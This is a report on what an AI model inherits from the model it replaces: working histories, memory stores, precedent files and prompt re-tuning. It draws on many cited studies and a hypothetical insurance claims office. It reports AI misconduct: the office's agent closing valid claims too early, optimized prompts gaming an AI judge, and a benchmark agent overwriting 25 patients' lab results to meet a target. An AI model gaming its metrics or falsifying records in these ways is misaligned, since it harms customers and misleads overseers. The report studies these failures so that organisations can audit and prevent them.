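Choi and colleagues tried two edits to the working history when the models were swapped. One deleted the old model's reasoning but kept its actions, their results and its answers. The other replaced each session with a summary and kept the user's request word for word. Qwen3.5-27B wrote all the summaries.

This table covers Qwen3.5-27B taking over the shopping task from Qwen3.5-4B. The three columns for inherited history are calculated from the shifts reported in the paper.

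| Habit | Small model, own history | Large model, own history | Full inherited history | Reasoning removed | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per search query | 3.8 | 8.2 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 6.2 |
| Steps whose reasoning mentions checking | 25% | 32% | 25% | 35% | 38% |
| Steps whose reasoning mentions the budget | 46% | 60% | 48% | 56% | 57% |
| Sessions that end without a purchase | 17% | 1% | 14% | 8% | 11% |

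Neither edit to the history fully removed its influence on the larger model. Without the old reasoning to copy, the model went back to checking its work and watching the budget, but its queries stayed short, probably because the old queries were still in the record. Summaries brought the queries closer to their usual length, but the model still left 11% of sessions without a purchase.

Many offices may already be passing on histories without the old model's reasoning because, as Choi and colleagues point out, the major closed models do not expose their raw reasoning through standard interfaces. The histories still contain the old model's actions, letters and stated conclusions, which are enough to set a pattern for the new model.

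A summary can also change behavior in ways unrelated to the old model. In the research task, models given summaries searched more than either model did with its own history. *ContextEcho* also reports that condensing a long context does not reliably reset the manner a model has picked up from it.

Both edits can also make the new model perform worse. Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, found a similar trade-off when they switched models in the middle of programming tasks. The 500 tasks were real software problems with tests that checked each repair. They paired a cheap model with a more capable one from the same supplier (Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol) and switched in both directions.

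The new model received the full history, a summary or no history, and in every case it kept the files the old model had edited. The first two rows below give the share of later sessions completed in the study by Choi and colleagues, averaged over their three tasks. The other rows give the share of problems solved in the study by Ganz and colleagues, in which the old model wrote the summaries.

| Old model → new model | New model alone | Full history | Reasoning removed | Summary | No history |
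|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B → Qwen3.5-27B | 43.3% | 23.7% | 25.3% | 29.9% | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-27B → Qwen3.5-4B | 12.2% | 28.6% | 12.5% | 14.7% | not tested |
| Haiku 4.5 → Opus 4.7 | 79.2% | 69.2% | not tested | 71.8% | 72.4% |
| Opus 4.7 → Haiku 4.5 | 54.6% | 65.6% | not tested | 66.8% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna → Sol | 83.7% | 67.5% | not tested | 68.8% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol → Luna | 63.6% | 81.0% | not tested | 79.8% | 75.4% |

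In both studies, a capable model did better when given less of a weaker model's history, while a weak model lost much of the benefit of a stronger model's history when the researchers cut it. Replacing the full history with a summary roughly halved the small Qwen model's score, from 28.6% to 14.7%. In the programming study, the differences between full history and no history were statistically clear in all four directions. The differences between summaries and full histories were smaller and less consistent.

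How much the history helps also depends on the task. When Ganz and colleagues had Sol take over web research from Luna with the full history, Sol recovered 95.8% of the difference between the two models' own scores, but it recovered only 36% in the programming tasks. Apparently a weaker model's search results can help a stronger model even when the weaker model's programming attempts hinder it.

Ganz and colleagues found that telling the new model about the swap helped only a little. When they added a message to the full history explaining that a different model had done the earlier work, Opus's success rate rose from 69.3% to 70.5%, still well below the 78.8% it reached alone on the same problems.

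### Work that stays when the history goes

Even without the history, Opus and Sol did worse than alone, because they still had to continue from the old model's edited files. Opus lost 10 points when it inherited both the files and the history. Removing the history recovered about 3 of them, so most of the loss apparently came from the files. Sol lost about 16 points and recovered 12 when the history was removed, so most of its loss came from the history.

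When a new model takes over an open claim, the office can withhold the old model's messages but cannot unsend a letter telling the customer that the claim will close on Friday. If the customer gives up because of that letter, the new model may close the claim without having copied anything from the old model's messages. A reviewer therefore needs to know both what the new model read about the claim and what the old model had already done on it.

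Easy claims tend to close quickly, so the claims still open on swap day will also include a larger share of difficult ones than usual. Ganz and colleagues had the same problem because easy programming tasks often ended before the planned switch. They compared every version, including each model working alone, on the same set of tasks that had reached the switch. If the auditors instead compare inherited claims with all claims from the previous year, the new model may look worse than it is.

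Starting over can cost less than continuing. In the programming study, having Opus start over cost an average of $0.90 per problem, including Haiku's discarded work, while having it continue from Haiku's full history cost $1.61. For the GPT pair, continuing cost less, at $0.36 against $0.51 for starting over. These costs depend on suppliers' prices. In a claims office, starting over might also mean asking customers for documents again.

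### Choosing what to hand over

None of these studies shows misconduct passing from one model to the next in a real organization. Menon and colleagues come closest, but they ran simulations with goals they had assigned. The other experiments measured work habits, manner or task success. They make it plausible that the claims office's histories carry wrong closures over to the new model, but they give no figure that the auditors could subtract from their 6 in 100.

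The operator still has to decide what the new model receives for each open claim:

| Handed over | What it preserves | What can still carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | Everything the old model found, tried and planned | Its reasoning, actions and conclusions |
| History without reasoning | Actions, results and letters | Habits visible in the actions, and conclusions stated in letters |
| Summary | The facts that its writer thought useful | Wrong conclusions, and the effects of omitted facts |
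| No history, only original records | The customer's emails, the policy, uploaded documents and dates of letters | The effects of what the old model had already done |

Passing on the full history by default is risky if the old model was drifting. But it is also the option that helps most when the old model was more capable than the new one, so an office that moves to a cheaper model may have to give up some performance to get rid of the old model's habits.

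For the claims office, the original records are probably the best choice, because they contain nearly everything an adjuster would need and the new model can read the customer's email directly. A programming agent in the middle of a long repair has no comparable set of records, so a summary may be the only practical alternative to the full history.

Choi and colleagues asked for a summary that would let another assistant continue from where the work had stopped, which encourages the writer to pass on the old plan. The office could instead ask for a dated list of documents received and letters sent, with no conclusions or next steps. That should carry over less of the old model's judgment, though neither study tested such a summary.

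Software should also record which model wrote each turn, as Khraishi and colleagues recommend, so that the history can be edited selectively if the model changes more than once. In tests with repeated swaps, Choi and colleagues summarized only the weaker model's sessions and left the stronger model's intact. This worked better than passing on the full history in all 16 combinations of task, model pair and starting order. An office worried about drift would choose which sessions to summarize based on how the model behaved in them instead of how strong it was.

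Khraishi and colleagues advise replaying old histories through the candidate model before an upgrade. The claims office could copy past claims as they stood on day eight and run the new model twice on each, once with the full history and once with only the original records. If the model closes more valid claims on day nine with the full history, the history is carrying over the habit of closing them. Both runs need the same prompt, tools and precedent file, so testing the effects of those takes additional runs.

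After the swap, ordinary work allows a rougher comparison between inherited claims and claims that customers open later, which have no working history from the old model. If the new model wrongly closes a smaller share of the later claims than of inherited claims of the same age and type, the histories or the old model's earlier actions are likely causes, and the problem should fade as the inherited claims run out. If the rate is 6 in 100 in both groups, the histories are probably not the main cause, but the new model may still be receiving the old model's precedents and notes when it handles new claims.

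## Checking memory stores and documents the old model wrote

The histories of open claims stop mattering once those claims close. The precedent file and the agent's notes matter for much longer, because the software searches them for every new claim. They are also harder to check than a prompt, because a store can hold thousands of entries and the new model receives only the few that each search returns.

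### From an event to a closure

In the claims office, the customer sent an email in March, but the old model left it out of its summary. This omission is hard to notice later because the entry is accurate in saying that the upload form had no invoice by day 9. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) cites work by Zahn and Chana in which condensing an agent's context lost 60% of the facts and silently dropped constraints on its behavior. If a summary drops the thirty-day rule in the same way, a later reader will find the closure but not the rule it broke.

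The wording also matters, because "Closed as abandoned" suggests that the customer gave up, while "Closed by the agent on day 9 after one reminder" describes the same closure and shows that it came too early.

Next, a search selects the entry. The software usually converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for texts with similar meanings, and returns the entries closest to the current claim. An entry can be a close match even if the earlier decision was wrong. In Spark, the memory product that Tablan and colleagues tested, the agent that writes an entry also writes the question that a later agent might ask to find it, and the search relies mainly on that question. A hasty closure could therefore turn up more often than a careful decision if its question was better chosen.

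Changing the model can change search results even if the memory store stays the same. In *Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026), the model wrote a short plan for most searches, and the plan was used as the query. In an agent built this way, a new model writes different plans, so the same claim may bring up different precedents.

The search may also rank text higher because an AI wrote it, putting the old model's summary above the customer's email about the same pipe. An office can check its own store for this by taking claims that have both kinds of text on file and counting how often the search returns the AI-written one first.

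Finally, the new model reads the entry and follows it. The March entry records one decision, but the model treats it as a policy because it appears as an example in the prompt. Some systems strengthen this effect with explicit instructions. In the experiment by Tablan and colleagues, some memories had titles beginning "VERIFIED RULE", and a reminder told the agent to follow any such rule or state why it didn't apply. The reminder was reasonable because the benchmark had confirmed the solutions behind the rules. The claims office chooses its precedents for speed and a lack of complaints, so the same reminder would tell the model to treat mistaken decisions as rules.

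### When two models exchange stores

Goyal and Ray tested the recording, search and reading steps separately. They wrote 48 synthetic work histories with 160 questions each and used random codes as answers, so that no model could know them from training. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, then answered from four kinds of storage:

- the full history;
- the history cut into chunks, of which a search returned the eight closest;
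- notes that a model had written from the history;
- records with fixed fields, such as a project, the word "deadline" and a date, which a model had filled in.

Each model read its own notes and records, then the other model's. The first two formats could not be swapped this way because they keep the original text rather than a model's version of it.

| Storage | Llama, own store | Llama, Qwen's store | Qwen, own store | Qwen, Llama's store |
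|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 37.6% | 47.5% | 47.2% | 33.9% |
| Fixed-field records | 84.6% | 84.5% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Full history | 71.2% | same | 91.1% | same |
| Retrieved chunks | 53.5% | same | 56.5% | same |

Llama scored 9.91 points higher with Qwen's notes, and Qwen scored 13.28 points lower with Llama's, probably because Qwen's notes were better. In a preliminary check, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the evidence needed for the answers, while Llama's longer notes kept 64.5%.

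Before collecting these results, Goyal and Ray predicted that inherited notes would lower a model's performance by more than 5 points from its usual level, averaged over both directions of the swap. Instead, performance rose by about 1.5 points on average, because the large gain in one direction slightly outweighed the large loss in the other. The study therefore doesn't support a general rule that inherited notes do harm. But it shows that the direction of the swap can matter a great deal, so an office needs to test the direction it is going in.

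To find out where the errors came from, they gave each model the same question in three ways: with its normal search, with the right stored item placed in front of it, and with the original event. If a is the accuracy in each case, the losses are

search loss = a_stored − a_normal,
writing loss = a_original − a_stored,
remaining loss = 1 − a_original.

| Storage | Search loss | Writing loss | Remaining loss | Total |
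|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 3.6 points | 46.7 points | 8.1 points | 58.4 points |
| Retrieved chunks | 36.4 points | 0.5 points | 8.1 points | 45.0 points |

With notes, most of the damage came from the writer leaving facts out, while with chunks the facts were there but the search missed them. The claims office could run its burst-pipe claim through the same three steps. If the new model still closes the claim even when given the customer's email, there was another problem besides the missing email.

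Offices often replace the program that produces the embeddings used for search when they replace the model, and old and new embeddings don't match. When Goyal and Ray converted a whole index to a newer version of one such program, accuracy rose by 11.9 points. When they converted half of it, accuracy rose by only 5.0 points, and no error message appeared because both versions produced embeddings of the same length. An office that converts only part of its store may think the new model has forgotten cases when the search failed to find them.

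### Repairing notes, and the limits of fixed fields

Goyal and Ray also tried to repair the notes after a swap, aiming for 90% of the accuracy that the new model reached with a store built for it. Rewriting the notes from the notes alone missed this target in all 48 histories, whichever way the models were swapped. Rebuilding them from the full history succeeded in 34 of 48 when Qwen rebuilt them, at a median cost of about $0.76 in those 34 cases. Llama succeeded in none because it reached its output limit every time, though a larger limit might have changed that.

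The accuracy of the fixed-field records barely moved when the writer changed, but the researchers had designed the fields directly from the events in their histories, so every fact had a place to go. Suppose the claims office designs a record with the field "Invoice on upload form: yes/no". Every model will fill it in correctly, but an emailed invoice will go unrecorded however many times the office changes models. "Invoice received: date and channel" would be a better field. Whoever designs the fields should work from the written rules and the kinds of evidence customers send, not from the old model's summaries.

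This study measures recall of facts, but a model could remember every detail of a claim and still close it on day nine. It also covers only two small models and scripted histories, so its percentages won't apply to an insurer's files.

### How closely agents repeat what they retrieve

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) bears more directly on conduct, because the memories in its experiments were past cases and what the agent did in them. One agent wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, another planned a car's path, and a third identified attacks on a network. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini. The more similar a new case was to a retrieved one, the more similar the agent's output was to the old output. The researchers call this experience-following, and also found it with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

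Experience-following is useful when the old output was right. To see what happens when it wasn't, they let the memory grow in different ways from the same starting point:

| Cases added to memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those that an automatic AI check approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

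Storing every new case made two of the agents perform worse than adding none, and made almost no difference to the third. In the driving task, the researchers also tested a version in which they replaced the outputs in the retrieved cases with correct ones, changing nothing else. The agent that stored everything fell further behind this corrected version over time because it copied errors from retrieved cases, stored the copies and later retrieved those too.

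The claims office adds a claim to its precedent file if it closed within ten days without a complaint, but that doesn't show the claim was handled correctly. Suppose the old model wrongly closes 60 of 1,000 valid claims, and 50 of those pass this check. Of the 940 claims it handles properly, 470 pass. The file then receives 520 entries, and 50 of them, nearly 10%, are wrong, compared with 6% of all the claims the model handled. The error rate will be higher still among claims with a missing document, which are the precedents the search retrieves when a new claim is missing a document.

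Automatic cleaning has the same weakness. Xiong and colleagues tried deleting entries that the agent had used at least five times with poor average results. This raised accuracy on network attacks from 63.3% to 67.7% when a reliable check judged the results, but lowered it from 60.7% to 53.1% when an AI model judged them. An office that deletes precedents associated with slow closures could remove the good ones.

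The experiments did not include a model swap, but experience-following creates a problem for anyone who investigates a swap late. In July the new model follows the March entry and closes a claim on day nine. At the end of the month, the scheduled job prompts the new model to summarize that closure for the precedent file. By autumn the file contains the new model's own summaries of many hasty closures, and deleting the old model's entries will no longer remove the pattern. It is therefore best to test the store before the new model starts adding to it.

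### Whether memories keep their writer's mark

Several studies have given one model's memories to another on purpose, mostly in the hope that they would help. Generally they do. Kim and colleagues built memories from programming tasks and tested them on different kinds of programming tasks. These are the average success rates over three benchmarks:

| Model doing the work | No memory | Another model's memories | Its own memories |
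|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 51.5% | 51.8% (DeepSeek V3.2), 52.8% (Qwen3-Coder) | 54.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48.6% | 50.1% (GPT-5-mini) | 51.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 40.2% | 41.3% (GPT-5-mini) | 41.3% |

Models performed better with another model's memories than with none in all four pairings, but worse than with their own in three. Kim and colleagues suggest that memories may contain biases specific to the model that wrote them. Another possible reason is that a model's notes on its own failures, like the corrections operators add to a prompt, are less useful to a model that fails in different ways. The gaps are small whichever explanation is right.

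Tablan and colleagues found larger gains in simulated customer service at a bank. The agent could search about 700 policy documents, and after each conversation it wrote a rule of the form "when this happens, do that". Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of conversations with no memory, 17.0% while building up its own rules, and 28.9% with rules written by Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet succeeded in 24.8% with no memory, 39.7% with its own rules, and 31.4% with Mistral's.

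These rules came from verified corrections and were tested on the same 97 tasks that had produced them, so the result applies to situations that recur. The researchers work for the company that sells Spark, and they ran each condition once. They also concede that a rule general enough to help another model can also misfire on a case that only looks similar. For example, a burst pipe with an emailed invoice looks much like one without an invoice.

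They cite an earlier study, *MemCollab*, in which a model could score lower with borrowed memories than with no memory, because the memories recorded the shortcuts of the model that wrote them along with useful knowledge. By contrast, Bo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *ViLoMem* that a small model did slightly better on problems with pictures when it used memories of larger models' mistakes instead of its own. The larger models' scores changed little. But the same two Qwen models apparently wrote up every model's mistakes, so we can learn little from this result about differences in how models write.

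The results most relevant to drift are about how cautious agents are. In *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a mix of ordinary questions and unanswerable ones, which had false premises, invented names or too little information. A good agent declines the unanswerable questions or asks for clarification. Each agent could search Wikipedia and received up to two memories from earlier questions.

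When DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B exchanged memories, the combined score for both kinds of question was higher than the score without memory in six of eight comparisons. Scores with borrowed memories were higher than scores with the model's own memories in four comparisons and lower in four, so using another model's memories did not consistently lower scores here. Moving memories to a different set of questions caused more problems than moving them to a different model.

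Memory changed these agents' behavior more than their knowledge. In a test on one set of questions, each model used its own memories, written as step-by-step procedures. These memories raised DeepSeek's rate of acceptable responses to unanswerable questions from 19.5% to 60.8%, but raised Qwen's only from 20.2% to 30.8%. Neither model became better at answering the ordinary questions.

Tan and colleagues then tested whether the memories helped by guiding the agent's decision or by leading it to better evidence. In one version, the agent saw the memory but had to use the searches it had made without it. In the other, it had the searches that the memory had led to, but not the memory itself. The first version generally kept more of the gain, more clearly for DeepSeek than for Qwen, so the memories seem to have worked mainly by guiding the decision.

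If memory can make one agent more willing to say "I can't answer that", it can plausibly make another more willing to close a claim, though none of these studies tested that. Turning on the email search may therefore not be enough. The new model might find more documents and still decide when to stop waiting based on the precedent file.

### Facts and habits pull in different directions

An office that wants to recover lost facts should keep the raw history. In Goyal and Ray's study, models answered 71% to 91% of questions from the full history and 34% to 48% from notes, and repair was possible only with the full history. But in the experiments on working histories, the full history also passed on an old model's habits most strongly.

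Kim and colleagues found something similar when they compared memory formats. Raw records of commands and their results raised GPT-5-mini's average over six benchmarks from 52.3% to 53.4%, while short general lessons raised it to 56.0%. In one case, an agent given raw records copied commands from an unrelated task and the run failed. General lessons can also be misapplied, and the researchers describe an agent that used a lesson about rigorous checking to justify a shortcut.

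The office can avoid most of this conflict by keeping the raw history in an archive for auditors and the rebuilding process, and giving the new model only the facts drawn from it. An insurer's archive will contain personal data, so Goyal and Ray sensibly recommend encryption, limited access and a deletion schedule.

### Three levels of cleaning

An office can clean a memory store more or less thoroughly. In this table, "charter" means the document that sets out the claims office's purpose.

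| Level | What the new model receives | What can still come from the old model | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the store | All existing precedents, notes and documents | Omissions, wording and decisions | Nothing at first |
| Rebuild from raw records | New entries based on emails, invoices, policies and claim logs | Decisions in the logs, and gaps where it never asked for a document | Work, and new omissions by whoever rebuilds |
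| Start from the charter and rules | The charter, the written rules and the current targets | Very little, unless it helped to draft the rules | Useful knowledge that exists only in the store |

Rebuilding precedents from raw records removes the old model's summaries but can bring back its decisions. The raw record of the March claim includes the customer's email, but it also includes the status "closed, abandoned" and the date. If a model writes new precedents from a thousand such records, it may well record the office's tendency to close claims on day nine as normal practice.

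To prevent this, the office can hide the old model's decisions from whoever rebuilds the store and supply only what customers, contractors and staff provided. Cases without outcomes are not much use as precedents, so human adjusters would have to decide a sample of perhaps 200 claims again under the thirty-day rule, and the new file would contain those decisions. Some evidence will still be missing, because a customer whose claim closed on day nine had no reason to send anything on day twelve.

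It also matters which model rebuilds the store. The old model shouldn't do it, and the new one will miss some things too. Llama did better with Qwen's notes than with its own. Before using a rebuilt store, the office should take some claims, list the facts that decide each one, and count how many appear in the new entries.

Starting from the charter and rules removes the most of what the old model wrote, but it can create new errors that look like drift. Without the old file, the agent might not know that a local plumbing firm sends its invoices by post two weeks late, and so would close those claims too early. A high rate of wrong closures at this level therefore doesn't prove that the old store was harmless.

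### Labeling who wrote what

Choosing entries to remove requires knowing where they came from. The following labels are best added before the swap, while people still remember.

1. List every place the agent's software can search. Besides the precedent file and notes, this may include letter templates, help pages, training material and answers to common questions. The old model may have drafted some that now carry a manager's name.

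2. Give each entry an author: a customer or other outsider, staff, the old model, the old model with edits by staff, or unknown. Staff documents based on the old model's summaries need their own label, because a person who reads only "abandoned" will repeat the same omission in better prose.

3. Establish authorship from account names, request logs and version histories. Guessing from style will go wrong on drafts that staff have edited. If the logs don't settle it, use "unknown" and test those entries as a class of their own.

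4. Record how the entry came about. Goyal and Ray recommend keeping the model, prompt, field design and search settings behind each store. The office should add the original records, the rule that selected the case, and any precedents that were in the prompt when the model made the decision. That last item makes it possible to trace a closure in July back to the entry from March.

5. Follow entries that the software has merged. Spark folds similar memories together and also derives new ones, which no agent wrote, from groups of old ones. If a general rule such as "Close pipe claims promptly" came from forty of the old model's closures, deleting the forty will leave the rule in place.

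The labels are for the investigator. Adding "written by the old model" to the text the new model reads is unlikely to cancel an entry's influence, because telling a model about a swap helped so little in Ganz and colleagues' programming tests.

### Removing one class at a time

With the entries labeled, the office can test each class on copies of past claims.

1. Freeze the store. Tablan and colleagues did this when their models exchanged memories, so that every task met the same entries. If the agent keeps writing during the test, the later claims will run on a different store from the earlier ones.

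2. Run the new model on the full store and log what the search returns for each claim. If the old model's precedents turn up for only one claim in ten, a random sample of 200 will contain about 20 that could show an effect. It is better to choose the test claims from those where the class does turn up, and to remember afterward that the result applies only to them.

3. Remove one class together with everything derived from it, and rebuild the search index. Keep the prompt, tools, embedding program and ten-day target as they were. The old model's precedents are a natural place to start, followed by its notes, then staff documents based on its summaries.

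4. Watch what fills the gap. A search that must return three entries will return the next three closest, and they may be just as bad. Run the claims again with those places left empty. If wrong closures fall only when the places are empty, the replacement entries are probably carrying the same pattern.

5. Restore the class and remove the next one. Then, as with suspect prompt lines, run a version with all the suspect classes gone. It also helps to add single classes back to the stripped store. If one brings the hasty closures back by itself, that is stronger evidence than a small improvement when it goes.

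6. Correct individual entries in the class that matters. Xiong and colleagues kept the retrieved cases and changed only the recorded outputs, and the office can do the same. It could change the March entry to "Burst pipe, invoice arrived by email on day 6. Paid." If the new model then pays the July claim, the decision in the entry was doing the damage, and the office can correct its precedents without giving them up.

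As in the prompt check, the office should record the reason for each wrong closure, because removing the old precedents might stop the agent from overlooking emails but not from closing the claims of customers who are slow to reply.

Before using the cleaned store, the office also has to change the monthly job that writes the precedents. Otherwise the job will start filling the store with hasty closures again, now written by the new model.

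## Tracking how operators re-tune the new model to the old metrics

Re-tuning can bring the old model's behavior back within weeks, even if an office has cleaned the prompt, the histories and the memory store. To re-tune, operators run tests, find where the new model falls short of the old one, change a prompt or a setting, and repeat until the new model passes.

Nobody in this loop has to intend any misconduct.

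### The loop at two companies

*Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes re-tuning at Tursio, whose software turns plain-English questions into database queries. Tursio built the product on GPT-4-32k and moved to GPT-4.5-preview when OpenAI scheduled the older model for withdrawal. OpenAI soon withdrew GPT-4.5-preview too, at three months' notice, and Tursio moved to GPT-4.1.

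Tursio's old prompts passed all of its tests on GPT-4-32k, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally and inferred less of what users had left unsaid. For example, when a question mentioned "the last three months", it failed to put the results in order. Tursio now handles each new model in five steps:

1. Run a set of 110 questions, based on customers' real workloads, to find the tasks that fail.
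2. Update the prompts for those tasks.
3. Use the supplier's prompting guide as a reference for the changes.
4. Rerun the questions, and repeat the second and third steps until all of them pass.
5. Run the tests that protect existing work. If any fail, add questions to the set and start again.

The rewritten prompts brought GPT-4.1 back to 100%. Tursio's first migration took a couple of months, and this procedure cut that to a couple of weeks.

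The loop suits database queries, where an engineer can usually check whether an answer is right. But it treats every failed test as a fault in the prompt. If the new model fails because the expected answer was wrong, the test needs correcting, and the five steps don't include checking for that.

Verint uses the old model as its benchmark for acceptable quality, but its grading method lets a new model score higher. Casey and colleagues were replacing Claude 3 Haiku in a system that answers questions from company documents, mainly for customer-service staff. They graded each candidate's answers against the source documents rather than Haiku's answers, so a candidate could gain by being right where Haiku was wrong. All five finalists gave more correct answers than Haiku on both test sets.

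Other limits in Verint's procedure do come from the old model. Verint drops any candidate that is significantly slower than the old model or answers "I don't know" significantly more often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat Haiku by an estimated 10 points on one test set and 7 on the other, but Verint rejected it because its median response took 1.7 to 1.9 seconds, compared with Haiku's 1.1 to 1.2.

That is a sensible choice when a customer is waiting for an answer. But in the claims office, a similar rule on time to closure would reject any model that waits the full thirty days. The office could then have a model that closes claims too soon before its operators had edited any prompts.

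### When the old prompt works without changes

Casey and colleagues also tested whether adapting the prompt would improve the new models. They report results for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, comparing five adapted prompts with the one written for Haiku. Two of the adapted prompts came from MIPROv2, a program that searches for instructions and examples that raise a chosen score. The table shows the change in the share of correct answers, in percentage points, with 90% intervals.

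| Adapted prompt | Verint's own questions | HotpotQA, a public question set |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's prompt optimizer | +2.5 (−1.6 to 7.0) | −3.3 (−6.6 to −0.1) |
| MIPROv2, scored on word overlap | +8.0 (3.0 to 13.7) | −0.5 (−4.0 to 3.1) |
| MIPROv2, scored on Verint's correctness metric | +6.6 (1.7 to 12.2) | −2.2 (−5.9 to 1.4) |
| Key instructions in capitals | +2.6 (−2.0 to 7.6) | +1.7 (−1.1 to 4.6) |
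| Capitals and a request for evidence | +2.0 (−2.3 to 6.5) | 0.0 (−2.7 to 2.6) |

No adapted prompt was clearly better on both test sets, and the researchers concluded that the old prompt "generalizes surprisingly well across models". The sets were small, so the researchers may have missed modest improvements. Still, an office shouldn't assume that a new model needs re-tuning. It should first run the inherited prompt unchanged and, if that works, ask what any later edits are for.

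The MIPROv2 prompts also changed how often the model declined to answer. On Verint's own questions, "I don't know" responses rose from 2.1% to 7.5% with one prompt and 6.4% with the other. The researchers welcomed this because the model made fewer errors, but neither score was meant to increase refusals. Tuning for speed could similarly change how often a claims agent asks for documents.

Re-tuning can also remove useful instructions. Davari, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation*, moved prompts optimized for GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o and ran 15 rounds of an existing optimizer that learns only from wrong answers. On a task about a table of penguins, re-tuning lowered the transferred prompt's score from 95.8% to 92.3%. On a task about geometric shapes, it raised the score from 58.2% to 75.1%, but optimizing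 from a plain prompt reached 79.0%.

The researchers attribute this to instruction loss, in which edits that fix a few failures delete lines that were helping elsewhere. To prevent it, they had a model identify and keep the parts of the prompt that had led to correct answers. Combined with averaging over several critiques, this raised the two final scores to 98.0% and 84.5%.

The remedy protects only instructions that improve the score. The thirty-day rule in the claims prompt slows closures, so an optimizer that measures success by speed would have no basis for keeping it.

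### How selection brings the misconduct back

Suppose the operators try several versions of the prompt and keep the one with the fastest closures. Each version has a 10% chance of inducing wrongful closures, and the versions that do so are the fastest. If the versions are independent, the chance that at least one of n versions induces wrongful closures is

1 − 0.9ⁿ.

The chance that at least one version is harmful is 10% with one version, 65% with 10 and 88% with 20. Since the operators keep the fastest version, these are also the chances that they adopt a harmful one, and they may never learn why it is fast.

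The 10% figure is invented, and real edits are rarely independent because operators build on whatever worked last time. An office can estimate its own figure by checking the wrong-closure rate of every version it tried, including the ones it rejected.

Operators may instead stop at the first version that meets the target. Let p be the chance that a version meets it by closing valid claims, and q the chance that a version meets it properly. The chance that the accepted version is harmful is then

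p / (p + q).

If p is 10% and q is 30%, a quarter of accepted versions will be harmful. If q is also 10%, half will be. If no version can meet the target properly, every accepted version will be harmful, and anyone who keeps trying will eventually find one. So before anyone edits the prompt, the office should find out whether a careful human adjuster could meet the ten-day target under the written rule.

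Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, makes the general point that an optimizer can exploit a flaw in its metric without understanding the flaw, just by keeping the outputs that score highest.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a real case in which an AI judge graded the explanations another AI system gave for the defects it reported. An automatic optimizer rewrote that system's prompt so that every explanation opened with boilerplate full of the judge's preferred terms. According to Wahi, the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

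The judge matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 directories the developers had used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 code repositories.

How often rewritten prompts game their criteria depends on the optimizer. In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) compared their own program, PrefPO, with an earlier one, TextGrad. Both rewrite prompts to meet stated criteria. A separate AI judge flagged 85.8% of TextGrad's prompts and 37.2% of PrefPO's for gaming the criteria. The judge can be wrong, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference is large.

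Even a carefully checked metric can be gamed. Verint's best metric accepted an estimated 38% of the wrong answers to its own questions, with a 90% interval of 19% to 58%. Casey and colleagues correct for such errors when they compare models, assuming that the error rate is the same for every system. That assumption is less safe once operators tune a prompt against the metric, because tuning favors wrong answers that the metric accepts.

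### When the metric rewards the misconduct

If a behavior persists after operators re-tune the new model, that can be evidence about incentives. A speed target rewards hasty closures whichever model makes them. If the office starts a new model on clean state and that model begins closing valid claims only after operators tune it for speed, the next model may well do the same.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether different models develop similar faults when trained toward the same target. They had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated readers chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the message most readers preferred. In one version of the training, the model also learned to predict the readers'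 comments.

GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content. These are the rates before and after the version with comments:

| Share of messages with harmful content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches that misrepresent the product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Campaign statements with disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Campaign statements with populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
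| Posts that encourage unsafe behavior | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Posts with disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. But most of the increases were small. For example, the rate of misleading sales pitches rose by about 1 in 300 for each model.

The last row shows how re-tuning could mislead an auditor. Suppose a company replaces the trained Llama with the untrained Qwen, and the rate of disinformation falls from 5.5% to 1.7%. The company then trains Qwen on the same kind of reader approval, and the rate rises to 4.8%. An auditor who saw only the 5.5% and 4.8% figures would conclude that the problem had persisted through the switch, although nothing had carried over from Llama to Qwen.

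But training had lowered Llama's rate from 7.8% to 5.5%, so the same target moved the two models in opposite directions. Both models ended near 5%, which may be a coincidence.

Performance targets can also lead to misconduct without any tuning. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 scenarios in which a performance target conflicts with a rule. In one, an agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients on file qualify. The model MiniMax-M2.7 overwrote the lab results of the other 25 and called the changes corrections.

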